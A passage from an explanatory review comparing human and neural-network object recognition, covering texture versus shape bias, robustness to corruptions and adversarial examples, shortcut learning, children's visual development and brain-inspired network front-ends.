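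The familiarity and attenuation hypotheses can both be true, because familiarity concerns features that the network never learned, while attenuation concerns features that it learned but ignores for the class in question. A method like COSTARR can recover only the ignored features.

### People and unfamiliar objects

People can decline to name an object, and they can learn a name for it from a single example. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested the second ability in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They used Omniglot, the collection of characters that the digit classifier had confidently labelled as digits. Participants saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from the same alphabet. They made errors on 4.5% of trials.

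A standard convolutional network trained on characters from other alphabets had an error rate of 13.5%. Another network, trained to judge whether two images show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0%. Lake and colleagues' own program, which represents characters as sequences of pen strokes, had an error rate of 3.3%. So even in 2015, a machine with suitable built-in knowledge could learn from one example. The participants had an advantage too, since they had been reading and writing for most of their lives.

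Children also have to decide which other things a new name applies to. In *The importance of shape in early lexical learning* (1988), Landau, Smith and Jones showed two- and three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. Participants tended to choose objects of the same shape, even if the size or texture was different. This tendency was stronger in older participants, and stronger when the object was given a name than when participants were only asked which objects were alike.

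Shape is a useful guide for a child because many everyday nouns refer to things of similar shape. Smith and colleagues found in 2002 that children can learn to rely on it. Over several weeks, they taught 17-month-olds invented names for groups of objects with the same shape. The children then applied other new names to objects of similar shape, and learned object names faster outside the laboratory.

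Networks can show something similar. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues gave ImageNet-trained networks one example of an unfamiliar object, using the kind of pictures psychologists show children. The networks matched objects by shape more than by colour. This is compatible with the finding that such networks often favour texture over shape, because colour and texture are different cues.

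It is hard to say how much better people are than networks at rejecting unseen classes, because few experiments give both the same unfamiliar objects and the same chance to decline. In the sixteen-category laboratory task, someone who saw a giraffe would have to click on the wrong animal or let the time run out, which also counts as an error. The person's answer would look as mistaken as the classifier's, even if the person recognized the giraffe. The experiment by Burgert and colleagues comes closer because it offered a "not clear" button, but all its photographs showed listed classes.

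Experience also limits what animals can see. In 1970, Blakemore and Cooper reported that kittens raised around only vertical or only horizontal stripes later seemed almost blind to contours in the other direction. When an experimenter shook a rod, a kitten raised with vertical stripes would play with it if it was upright and ignore it if it was horizontal. A brain, like a network, may fail to detect features that were missing from its early experience. People's ability to spot a new kind of object therefore probably depends on having seen many other kinds.

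### Models that accept any class name

With an image-text model like CLIP, the user can add "giraffe" to the list of labels at any time, but this only helps if they expect giraffes. If the list has only cat, dog and bear, CLIP still has to pick one of them for a photo of a giraffe.

One remedy is to add many names that the user doesn't want, such as "giraffe", "umbrella" and "volcano", and to reject any image that fits one of them better than the wanted classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, such a negative word list beat the best score-based detector for six of eight image-text models, by 1.4 to 8.7 points. The size of the list and the choice of words seemed to matter most, probably because a list gives little help unless it includes the new object's name, which makes the object a known class, or something similar.

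Another detector compares class names with separate patches of the image as well as with the whole image. A small unfamiliar object can easily be missed when a model represents the whole image with one code. This detector was the best score-based detector for four of the eight models.

Even the right name on the list doesn't guarantee recognition. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five large collections of captioned images, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency f:

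$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires ten times as many examples. If a model got 50% right for concepts with a thousand training images and 60% for those with ten thousand, the formula would predict 70% for those with a hundred thousand.

Rare concepts might be harder for other reasons, since many are species or aircraft models that closely resemble others. But the trend remained when the researchers accounted for the similarity between test and training images, and it also appeared in artificial data. They also collected photographs of 290 rare concepts, and models did considerably worse on these than on ImageNet. So when a model seems to recognise a class it was never trained on, the reason is often that its training data contained many examples of that class.

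Newer models that generate text can name an object without choosing from a fixed list. Conti, Mancini and colleagues tested 13 of them in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025). Some of the wrong answers were only too general, such as "dog" for a particular breed, and the models did worse on finely divided categories. For an unfamiliar breed, "dog" is a much better answer than the wrong breed at 98.7% confidence, but a classifier with only breeds on its list cannot give it.

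## Does reliance on texture explain the failures?

In their paper on texture and shape, Geirhos and colleagues suggested that people cope well with distorted images because they rely on shape. They argued that rain, snow and other noise easily disrupt a surface pattern like fur but leave the object's shape fairly stable. If networks fail because they rely on texture, a network that relies less on texture should fail less often.

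To test whether reliance on texture explains the failures, researchers have changed the training images. But any change that weakens texture also changes other things about the images, so an improvement may have a different cause. The results also differ a lot between corruptions, drawings, adversarial examples and unseen classes.

### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting each ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its outline, but unrelated brush strokes replace the texture of its fur.

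They used BagNets to check that repainting had removed the local cues. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that classify an image from small patches and can't use how distant parts fit together. The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Guessing would give 0.5%.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on repainted images |
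|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A patch 9 pixels wide shows little more than a bit of fur or a piece of an edge, yet the smallest BagNet reaches 70.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs using only such patches. A network trained on ImageNet therefore has little need to learn the shapes of whole objects. But ResNet-50 is 23 points more accurate than the smallest BagNet, so it must be using information that those patches lack.

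Training on repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias on cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues also trained one network on repainted and ordinary photographs together, then trained a copy of it further on ordinary photographs alone. Gavrikov and Keuper later measured the shape bias of both networks in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). The last three columns show errors on ImageNet-C relative to AlexNet's, where lower is better.

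| Training images | Shape bias | Accuracy on clean photographs | All corruptions (mCE) | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 76.1% | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Repainted | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 |
| Both | 33% | 74.6% | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 |
| Both, then ordinary | 20% | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 |

Joint training improved results on 13 of the 15 corruptions, none of which the network had trained on. Training on repainted images alone helped with noise but made the network much worse on defocus and zoom blur, so its overall score was no better than the standard network's. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges, which blur removes.

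These results fit the texture explanation poorly. The network with the best overall score had a shape bias of only 33%. After further training on ordinary photographs, its shape bias returned to the standard level, but its corruption error was still lower than the standard network's, which shape bias can't explain.

The mCE somewhat understates the robustness of the network trained only on repainted images, because that network is also less accurate on clean photographs. In Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements, it kept 66% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 63% for the jointly trained network and 54% for the standard one. By this measure, robustness rose with shape bias, but the jointly trained network achieved about three quarters of the gain with a shape bias of only 33%.

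### Shape bias without robustness to corruptions

Repainting weakens texture, but it also makes the training images more varied. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects. They used edge maps, which are white-on-black line drawings that a program makes from photographs. Edge maps keep an object's contours and remove its texture, but they all have the same style.

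The researchers trained copies of a ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes. Every copy except the standard network trained first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture. The shape bias is calculated from these counts.

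| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

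Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They describe the network trained on edge maps as more shape-biased than the one trained on repainted photographs. It gave more shape answers, but its shape-bias ratio, the usual measure, was not higher. Their conclusion holds by either measure, because training on edge maps raised the ratio from 22% to 75% while accuracy on corruptions fell slightly, and the most robust network had a lower ratio than the others trained on altered images.

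The paintings themselves weren't essential. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs worked nearly as well.

The experiment was small, but the researchers found similar results with 200 classes and with larger networks. A more serious limitation is that networks can use shape in different ways. A network that has learned to rely on thin lines may be fragile because noise and blur disrupt them. The edge-map result shows that a preference for shape isn't enough for robustness, but a network that used shape more as people do might still be robust.

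Larger comparisons also count against a simple link between shape bias and robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. One version with a modern training recipe had a shape bias of just 17% but classified 50.0% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 39.8% for the version trained only on repainted images. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) tested many ways of altering training images and likewise found some correlation but no causal link.

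### The origin of texture bias, and its effect on drawings

Convolutional networks have no special difficulty learning shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

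Much of the texture bias seems to come from the way researchers prepare the training photographs. A standard recipe cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. This often cuts off part of the object's outline but leaves plenty of texture. Using a fixed central area instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues then kept the random rectangles but added other changes one after another:

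| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur and noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Rectangles of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes applied more often, longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The training objective, the task the network learns, mattered less. A network trained without class labels to match altered copies of the same photograph had a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained with labels on photographs altered in the same way had a shape bias of 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of the difference from the standard recipe.

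The texture explanation fits the failures on drawings better than those on corruptions, as expected, since drawings lack the textures of photographs. The ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images classified 30.1% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, compared with 24.1% for the standard network, even though it was 16 points less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Even here, reliance on texture explains only part of the failure. In the experiment by Hermann and colleagues, colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 of the 8.1 points of accuracy gained on sketches, but it raised shape bias by only 6 points. The later changes raised shape bias by another 36 points but accuracy on sketches by only 2.4. The small CLIP models from the section on drawings scored 42% to 49% on the same test, so training on drawings seems to help far more than reducing reliance on texture.

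### Shape bias and adversarial examples

Gavrikov and Keuper also attacked their networks. They limited changes to 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual ImageNet limit, because networks without adversarial training are so easy to fool. These are some of their results:

| Training | Shape bias | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Repainted images only | 81% | 60.2% | 12.3% |
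| Adversarial, limit 0.5/255 | 37% | 73.7% | 65.1% |
| Adversarial, limit 2/255 | 54% | 69.1% | 65.3% |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% | 52.6% |

Repainting raised the network's shape bias, but under attack the network was less accurate than the standard one and kept a slightly smaller share of its ordinary accuracy. Another network, trained with NoisyMix, had a shape bias of only 32% but classified 50.7% of the attacked images correctly.

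Adversarial training consistently raises shape bias. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, found that it rose from 22% to 70% in ResNet-50, with similar increases in AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also much better than a standard one at recognising objects without texture. When photographs that both networks had classified correctly were reduced to pure black and white, the adversarially trained network still recognised 54% of them, compared with 17% for the standard network. For silhouettes, the figures were 22% and 4%.

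Chen and colleagues also looked inside the networks for the cause. Adversarial training had made most filters smoother, so they let less pixel-level noise through. Many units came to respond to simple colours and patterns, and few clearly favoured shape. Shape bias may therefore be a side effect, since a network that can no longer use fine detail loses much of the texture and has to depend on what remains.

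The stronger shape bias did not reliably help with corruptions. Adversarial training raised AlexNet's accuracy on corrupted photographs from 35% to 45%, but it lowered ResNet-50's from 57% to 49% and GoogLeNet's from 58% to 39%. The test for each network used only photographs that both its standard and adversarially trained versions had classified correctly before corruption.

### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

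Adversarial examples and errors on noisy images have a closer connection, which doesn't involve texture. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Take a photograph that it classifies correctly and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and this part also has standard deviation σ. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the boundary must lie at a distance of

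$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. The noisy copies themselves lie much further away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, which puts a typical noisy copy at a distance of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. A classifier that copes with 99% of these large random changes can therefore still fail on a change 24 times smaller.

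Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and searched for the nearest adversarial example. Most of the distances to these examples were close to the linear prediction. The largest difference was for an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were somewhat further away than predicted.

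They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier, however curved its boundary. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image are misclassified, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. To increase that distance from 0.23 to 0.5 at the same noise level, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in 3.5 million. The theorem applies equally to a network that relies only on shape, so most noisy images will have an adversarial example close by unless the network makes almost no mistakes in noise.

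The theorem concerns distances from noisy images, so for clean photographs the evidence for the link comes from the measurements. The link does not always hold, since one adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small perturbations without getting better at handling noise. But training with noise made CIFAR-10 networks somewhat harder to attack. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found a much larger benefit on an artificial task where they knew the correct answer for every image. Noise training removed roughly 90% of the adversarial errors, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary between classes, where people would also hesitate.

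### Fine and coarse patterns

A network that resists noise or adversarial attacks does not resist corruptions in general, even though noise and attacks are closely related. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Noise training raised an ImageNet network's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it on those with fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

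In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain such trade-offs in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones (low frequency) that make up broad light and dark areas to fine ones (high frequency) that make up small details. Photographs consist mostly of coarse patterns, so random noise, which contains all frequencies equally, hides the fine patterns first. Fog and reduced contrast mainly affect the coarse patterns.

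The researchers added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 photographs. A standard network made many errors with all but the coarsest patterns. Adversarial training and noise training made networks much more tolerant of fine patterns but less tolerant of the coarsest. When the researchers added noise made up of only the coarsest patterns, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two. So these two kinds of training seem to make a network rely more on coarse patterns, which helps against noise but hurts when fog disturbs them.

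This account predicts that training on coarse noise should help with fog. Yin and colleagues made noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on it. Its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy may have fallen because the network learned to ignore coarse patterns, which also carry much of the information about the object. Training on a more varied set of changes did improve accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

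Coarse and fine patterns only partly match shape and texture. Texture is mostly fine detail, but so are the sharp edges that mark an object's contours. Across Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks, shape bias correlated at 0.66 with the ability to classify images from coarse patterns alone. One exception was the network trained on repainted images, which had the strongest shape bias but kept only 56% of its accuracy without fine detail, compared with 63% for the standard network. That fits its poor results on blurred photographs.

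### Unseen classes

Reliance on texture explains very little about why classifiers give confident answers for unseen classes. A classifier that relied only on shape would still have to assign a giraffe to one of its listed classes, and it could do so confidently if the outline fitted one class much better than the others. Texture could affect which wrong answer a classifier gives, and the giraffe's unusual patches might even help a detector reject it.

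Gavrikov and Keuper's tests don't show whether reliance on texture explains failures on unseen classes, because all their images show objects from listed classes. A more direct test would use a set of unseen classes such as NINCO and run the same detector on the features of a standard ResNet-50 and of one trained on repainted images. If reliance on texture were a major cause, the detector should be clearly better at separating known objects from unknown ones when it uses the second network's features.

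### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues called texture a possible "shortcut" in their 2018 paper, and in 2020 they published *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* on the wider idea. Training rewards a network for using any cue that predicts the label, even one people wouldn't use. The network fails when the cue disappears or points to the wrong class. Yin and colleagues describe an extreme example in which the position of a single pixel in each training image indicated the digit shown. Networks trained on these images did badly on images without the pixel.

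If this account is right, networks should pick up cues that people would never think of using, and they do. Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet photographs to leave only fine detail, so faint that people could hardly see anything. Networks trained and tested on these images still got more than 50% right. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes an earlier study in which networks had learned to associate polka dots with shower curtains.

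The cues a network relies on should also depend on its training data. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for everyday photographs depended most on shape, networks for medical images on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture. When a cue stops predicting the label, as texture does in Stylized-ImageNet, a network trained on those images should stop relying on it. The rise in shape bias to 81% after such training is good evidence for this.

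The account also helps explain failures on unseen classes, which reliance on texture does not explain. It fits the familiarity hypothesis, since training doesn't reward learning features that aren't needed for the listed classes.

If networks kept using a cue after it stopped predicting the label, or ignored a better cue that was just as easy to learn, that would count against shortcut learning. People seem to do something like this. Wichmann and Geirhos describe experiments by Malhotra and colleagues in which people learning to classify unfamiliar objects relied on shape even when texture predicted the class better. The networks did not show this preference. So the idea that learners use whichever cue predicts best fits these networks better than it fits people.

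Some results about networks also fit this explanation poorly. Gavrikov and Keuper found that networks with some ability to classify images from fine detail alone tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and drawings, but not on adversarial examples. If cues that people can barely see were generally fragile shortcuts, we would expect these networks to do worse on corrupted images and drawings. The argument by Ford and colleagues implies that even a network without shortcuts would have adversarial examples near most noisy images if it occasionally misclassified such images.

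The account's biggest weakness is that it can explain almost any failure after the fact. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise, and it classified 57% of very noisy photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 10% when the same noisy photographs had been saved as JPEG files, although people can barely see the difference. The account can explain this drop by saying that the network had learned a shortcut based on the exact statistics of fresh noise, but nobody had predicted it. To test the account properly, researchers have to name the cue first and then change only that cue.

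## Why do people cope so well, and is the comparison fair?

People may owe their robustness to long experience, to the first stages of processing in the eye and brain, to early years of blurred vision, or to signals that flow back from later brain areas to earlier ones. Researchers have tested most of these ideas by adding the proposed source of robustness to a network. If the network improves, that source can make a visual system more robust, but people may get their robustness another way. Studies of children also provide direct evidence for the role of experience.

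### What a five-year-old has seen

If robustness comes from decades of looking at things, young children should have little of it. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) gave a version of the sixteen-category task to 146 children aged 4 to 15 and to 9 adults. They made it a game in which each child played a character such as a spy or a detective. The child saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and then pointed to one of sixteen icons on a sheet, with no time limit. One group saw salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35% of the pixels, another saw eidolons and a third saw cue-conflict images.

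The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, made more mistakes than adults even on undistorted photographs. Much of the difference came from a few categories. The children recognised only 36% of clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on airplanes. As noise increased, they lost about the same share of their accuracy as adults. They also recognised more of the distorted images than VGG-19 and ResNeXt, two networks trained on ImageNet. Accuracy improved most between the youngest group and the 7- to 9-year-olds.

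Children also seemed to recognise objects much as adults do. Shape bias was 88% in the youngest group and no higher than 97% in any age group. On distorted images, people of different ages tended to fail on the same pictures. Their average error consistency, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.36, compared with 0.13 between people and networks.

Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a child has seen, by multiplying the time spent awake by the rate at which new images arrive. The eyes rest on one point at a time, and young children make about 2.56 of these fixations a second. Successive fixations often show nearly the same scene, so the researchers also tried slower rates. For a five-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day, the four rates give these totals:

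| A new image every | Images by the age of five |
|---|---|
| Minute | 1.3 million |
| 8 seconds | 10 million |
| Second | 79 million |
| Fixation | 202 million |

The comparison with the largest network, SWAG, is fairly clear. SWAG and the 13- to 15-year-olds both recognised about 65% of the more heavily distorted pictures. SWAG's training used 3.6 billion images twice each, for a total of 7.2 billion. The teenagers had made about 779 million fixations, so even by the highest estimate, which counts each fixation as an image, they had seen about a ninth as many.

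For smaller networks, whether children learn more efficiently depends on how one counts images. ImageNet has about as many images as a five-year-old has seen by the lowest estimate, but a network may go through them 90 times, for a total of about 115 million. BiT-M, trained on 14 million images, was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old, who would have seen a similar number at one every eight seconds. By that count, the child was no more efficient than BiT-M, but the child was more efficient if BiT-M's repeated passes through its images are included.

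A child's images may also be more useful than a network's, because children see the same cup from many angles, touch it, and choose where to look next. Huber and colleagues also suggest that dreaming and imagination might provide extra training images, though they did not test this. Their youngest participants were four, so much of the learning could have happened before then. The results are good evidence that a visual system can become robust without billions of images, but not that it can do so without much experience.

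Some abilities do develop later. A two-tone image is a photograph reduced to black and white patches, which adults often find meaningless until they have seen the original. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, 4- and 5-year-olds often misplaced parts of the object even after seeing the original. When asked to find a hat, many pointed to a hat-like outline in the wrong place. Young children seem less able than adults to use what they know about a picture to reorganise what they see.

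### Gain control

Cells in the visual system adjust their sensitivity to the activity around them. Vision scientists call this local gain control and often describe it as a division. In a simple version, a cell with input xᵢ responds with

$$R_i = \frac{x_i}{\sigma + \sum_j x_j}$$

where the sum covers the cell and its neighbours, and σ is a constant that keeps the response small when there is hardly any input. Suppose that two neighbouring cells receive inputs of 10 and 2, and σ is 1. They respond with 0.77 and 0.15. If haze halves both inputs, the responses are 0.71 and 0.14, so half the contrast costs only about 7% of the response.

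In their 2018 distortion study, Geirhos and colleagues proposed gain control as a possible source of human robustness but did not test it. Later evidence gives the idea little support. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) built several features of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, into a network and tested it on small images with the ImageNet-C corruptions. The only feature that improved overall accuracy on its own was a form of gain control, which raised it from 27.8% to just 28.3%.

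AlexNet and GoogLeNet both included a simple kind of gain control and VGG-16 did not, yet VGG-16 performed better under noise and low contrast in the 2017 experiments. The three networks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence for the same conclusion.

### A model of the visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues first compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaque monkeys. Networks that better predicted the cells' responses were also more accurate under very small adversarial attacks, with a correlation of 0.85.

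To find out whether the resemblance itself was useful, they replaced the first layers of a ResNet-50 with a fixed model of V1. It processes an image as follows:

1. Filters respond to short striped patterns of various widths and orientations. The researchers drew the filters' properties from measurements of real V1 cells.
2. Half of the units imitate simple cells, which respond only when light and dark stripes fall in the right places. The other half imitate complex cells, which respond to the same stripes even if they shift slightly.
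3. Each unit adds random noise, because real neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same image. If r is the unit's response and n is a random number from a standard bell curve, the output is

$$r + \sqrt{r}\,n$$

A response of 4 varies by about 2 in either direction. After this step, the remaining layers learn from ImageNet in the usual way. The table compares the new network with three others. The attacks on individual pixels were a sixteenth to a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit.

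| Network | Unaltered | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| With the V1 model | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Training on repainted images and adversarial noise | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |

The V1 model was much more accurate under small attacks, but only 1.2 points more accurate on corrupted images. Most of the protection against attacks depended on the random noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, while accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.5 points. The noise was less effective when added to an ordinary ResNet-50, so the filters mattered too.

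The protection was also much weaker against larger attacks. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the V1 model in front of a small CIFAR-10 network and attacked it at the standard limit of 8/255. The network got 9% of the attacked images right, compared with 31% for an adversarially trained one. They then replaced the V1 model with a mathematical transform that splits an image into patterns of different sizes, and added plain random noise. Accuracy on unaltered images dropped to 46%, but the network got up to 25% right under attack, so robustness to small attacks evidently doesn't require a close copy of the brain.

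Combining several versions of the V1 model can make it more robust to corruptions. *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions* (Baidya, Dapello and colleagues, 2021) tested eight variants, including one without noise and one with only coarse filters. None beat an ordinary ResNet-18 on all four groups of corruptions, but averaging the outputs of all eight raised accuracy on corrupted images by 38% relative to the ResNet-18. Combining eight networks usually helps anyway, so the researchers also combined eight copies of a single design. These combinations improved accuracy less, which suggests that the variety of cells was useful. Baidya and colleagues acknowledge that the brain presumably doesn't run eight separate networks and average their answers.

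Adding a model of the retina also helps. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), a retina stage followed by a V1 stage improved two networks' accuracy on corrupted images by 18% and 21%. These are relative gains, so a network that was right 25% of the time would reach about 30%. That is far too small an improvement to account for the advantage people had over networks of the same kind. Either early processing isn't the main source of human robustness, or these models leave out something important about early processing.

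### Blurred vision

Newborn babies see very poorly, and their vision sharpens over the following months. Even adults see clearly only near the centre of their gaze. A network trained on sharp photographs gets no such blurred input, and may come to depend on fine detail that noise and blur easily destroy.

Hojin Jang and Frank Tong tested this in 2024, in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur in convolutional neural networks*, by training networks on a mixture of clear and blurred images. Compared with standard networks, these relied more on shape, coped better with several kinds of noise and better predicted the brain's responses to objects. The result fits the frequency account from the previous section, since blurred training images force a network to use coarse patterns.

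It fits less well with the 2017 experiments by Dodge and Karam, in which training on blur did not improve accuracy on noise. The benefit may depend on the network and the mixture of images, which differed between the two studies.

Blur in infancy alone is a less convincing explanation. In an earlier study, Jang and Tong trained networks on images that gradually became sharper, as a baby's vision does. Networks that learned faces this way remained robust to blur, but networks that learned objects lost most of their robustness once the images became clear. If people are similar, the blur they see throughout life, at the edges of their vision and in things out of focus, probably matters more for recognising objects than blur in infancy.

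### Feedback and the mask

Feedback, which most of the tested networks lack, might let a first guess about an object influence how earlier brain areas process the image. The laboratory task limits this feedback by using brief viewing and a mask. The mask gives the early visual areas a new pattern to process, so they can't continue processing the picture.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the mask as reducing feedback as much as such experiments can, so some feedback may remain. The mask appears only after the picture has been on the screen for 200 milliseconds, and people can recognise an ordinary photograph in less time than that. Signals between neighbouring visual areas take only about ten milliseconds, so some have time to travel back before the mask appears.

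Two experiments suggest that this time is useful. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2018), Hanlin Tang and colleagues found that people could recognise objects with less than 15% of their area visible, but did much worse when a mask quickly followed the picture. In 2019, Kohitij Kar and colleagues reported that when monkeys recognised objects in images that networks got wrong, the information needed to identify the object appeared in the monkeys' brains about 30 milliseconds later than for easier images. Both results are consistent with the idea that hard images need extra rounds of processing.

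So the laboratory scores probably include some help from feedback. We can't tell how much from those scores alone, because the mask always appeared after the same delay. A better test would vary that delay and check whether shortening it reduces people's advantage on noisy images faster than their accuracy on clear ones.

Feedback wouldn't necessarily give people an ability that a one-way network can't have, because such a network can imitate a fixed number of rounds of feedback with extra layers. The brain may just do the same calculation with fewer resources.

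### What a score leaves out

Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they do in a particular situation. A tired person may stumble over a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Similarly, a wrong answer from a network or a person may reflect how the researchers asked the question rather than a lack of ability. Firestone recommends giving machines some human limitations, giving people some of the machines' limitations, and sometimes using different tasks for each so that both can show the same ability.

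Christina Funke and colleagues gave more practical advice in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021). One of their examples concerns how researchers choose images. An earlier study had cut photographs down to the smallest pieces that people could still recognise. Trimming these pieces slightly more caused a sharp fall in human accuracy but a smaller one for networks. Funke and colleagues instead started with the smallest pieces that a network could recognise, and trimming those caused a similarly sharp fall in the network's accuracy. The earlier result therefore may not reflect a basic difference between people and networks.

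The same problem affects many tests of robustness, because researchers usually choose distortions and images with people in mind. Huber and colleagues used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. They did this to avoid discouraging the children, but it also removed pictures that people find hard. Wichmann and Geirhos describe experiments in which researchers instead searched for views of objects that would fool networks. On these views, most networks' accuracy fell from 70% or 80% to below 20%. People easily recognise the published examples, but nobody searched for the views that people find hardest.

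Short viewing times mostly put people at a disadvantage. A photograph that is unclear at a glance may become obvious after a few seconds, so a test that shows it only briefly can underestimate what a person can recognise. Brief viewing is reasonable for studying rapid recognition, but it is a poor way to judge whether a person or a machine would do better at a job that allows time to look.

Forced choice can help or harm either people or networks, because it hides the difference between recognising an object and making a lucky guess. The number of options also affects how large the gap between them seems, as in the two-choice test on paintings and cartoons.

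Image resolution is harder to equalise. In the children's experiment, a picture 256 pixels wide covered about 4 degrees of the visual field, or 64 pixels per degree. The finest stripes such a picture can show are close to the limit of normal eyesight, which people reach only at the centre of their gaze. A network receives the exact value of every pixel. This difference probably matters little for heavy blur, but it matters for faint noise and adversarial perturbations, which a person may be unable to see.

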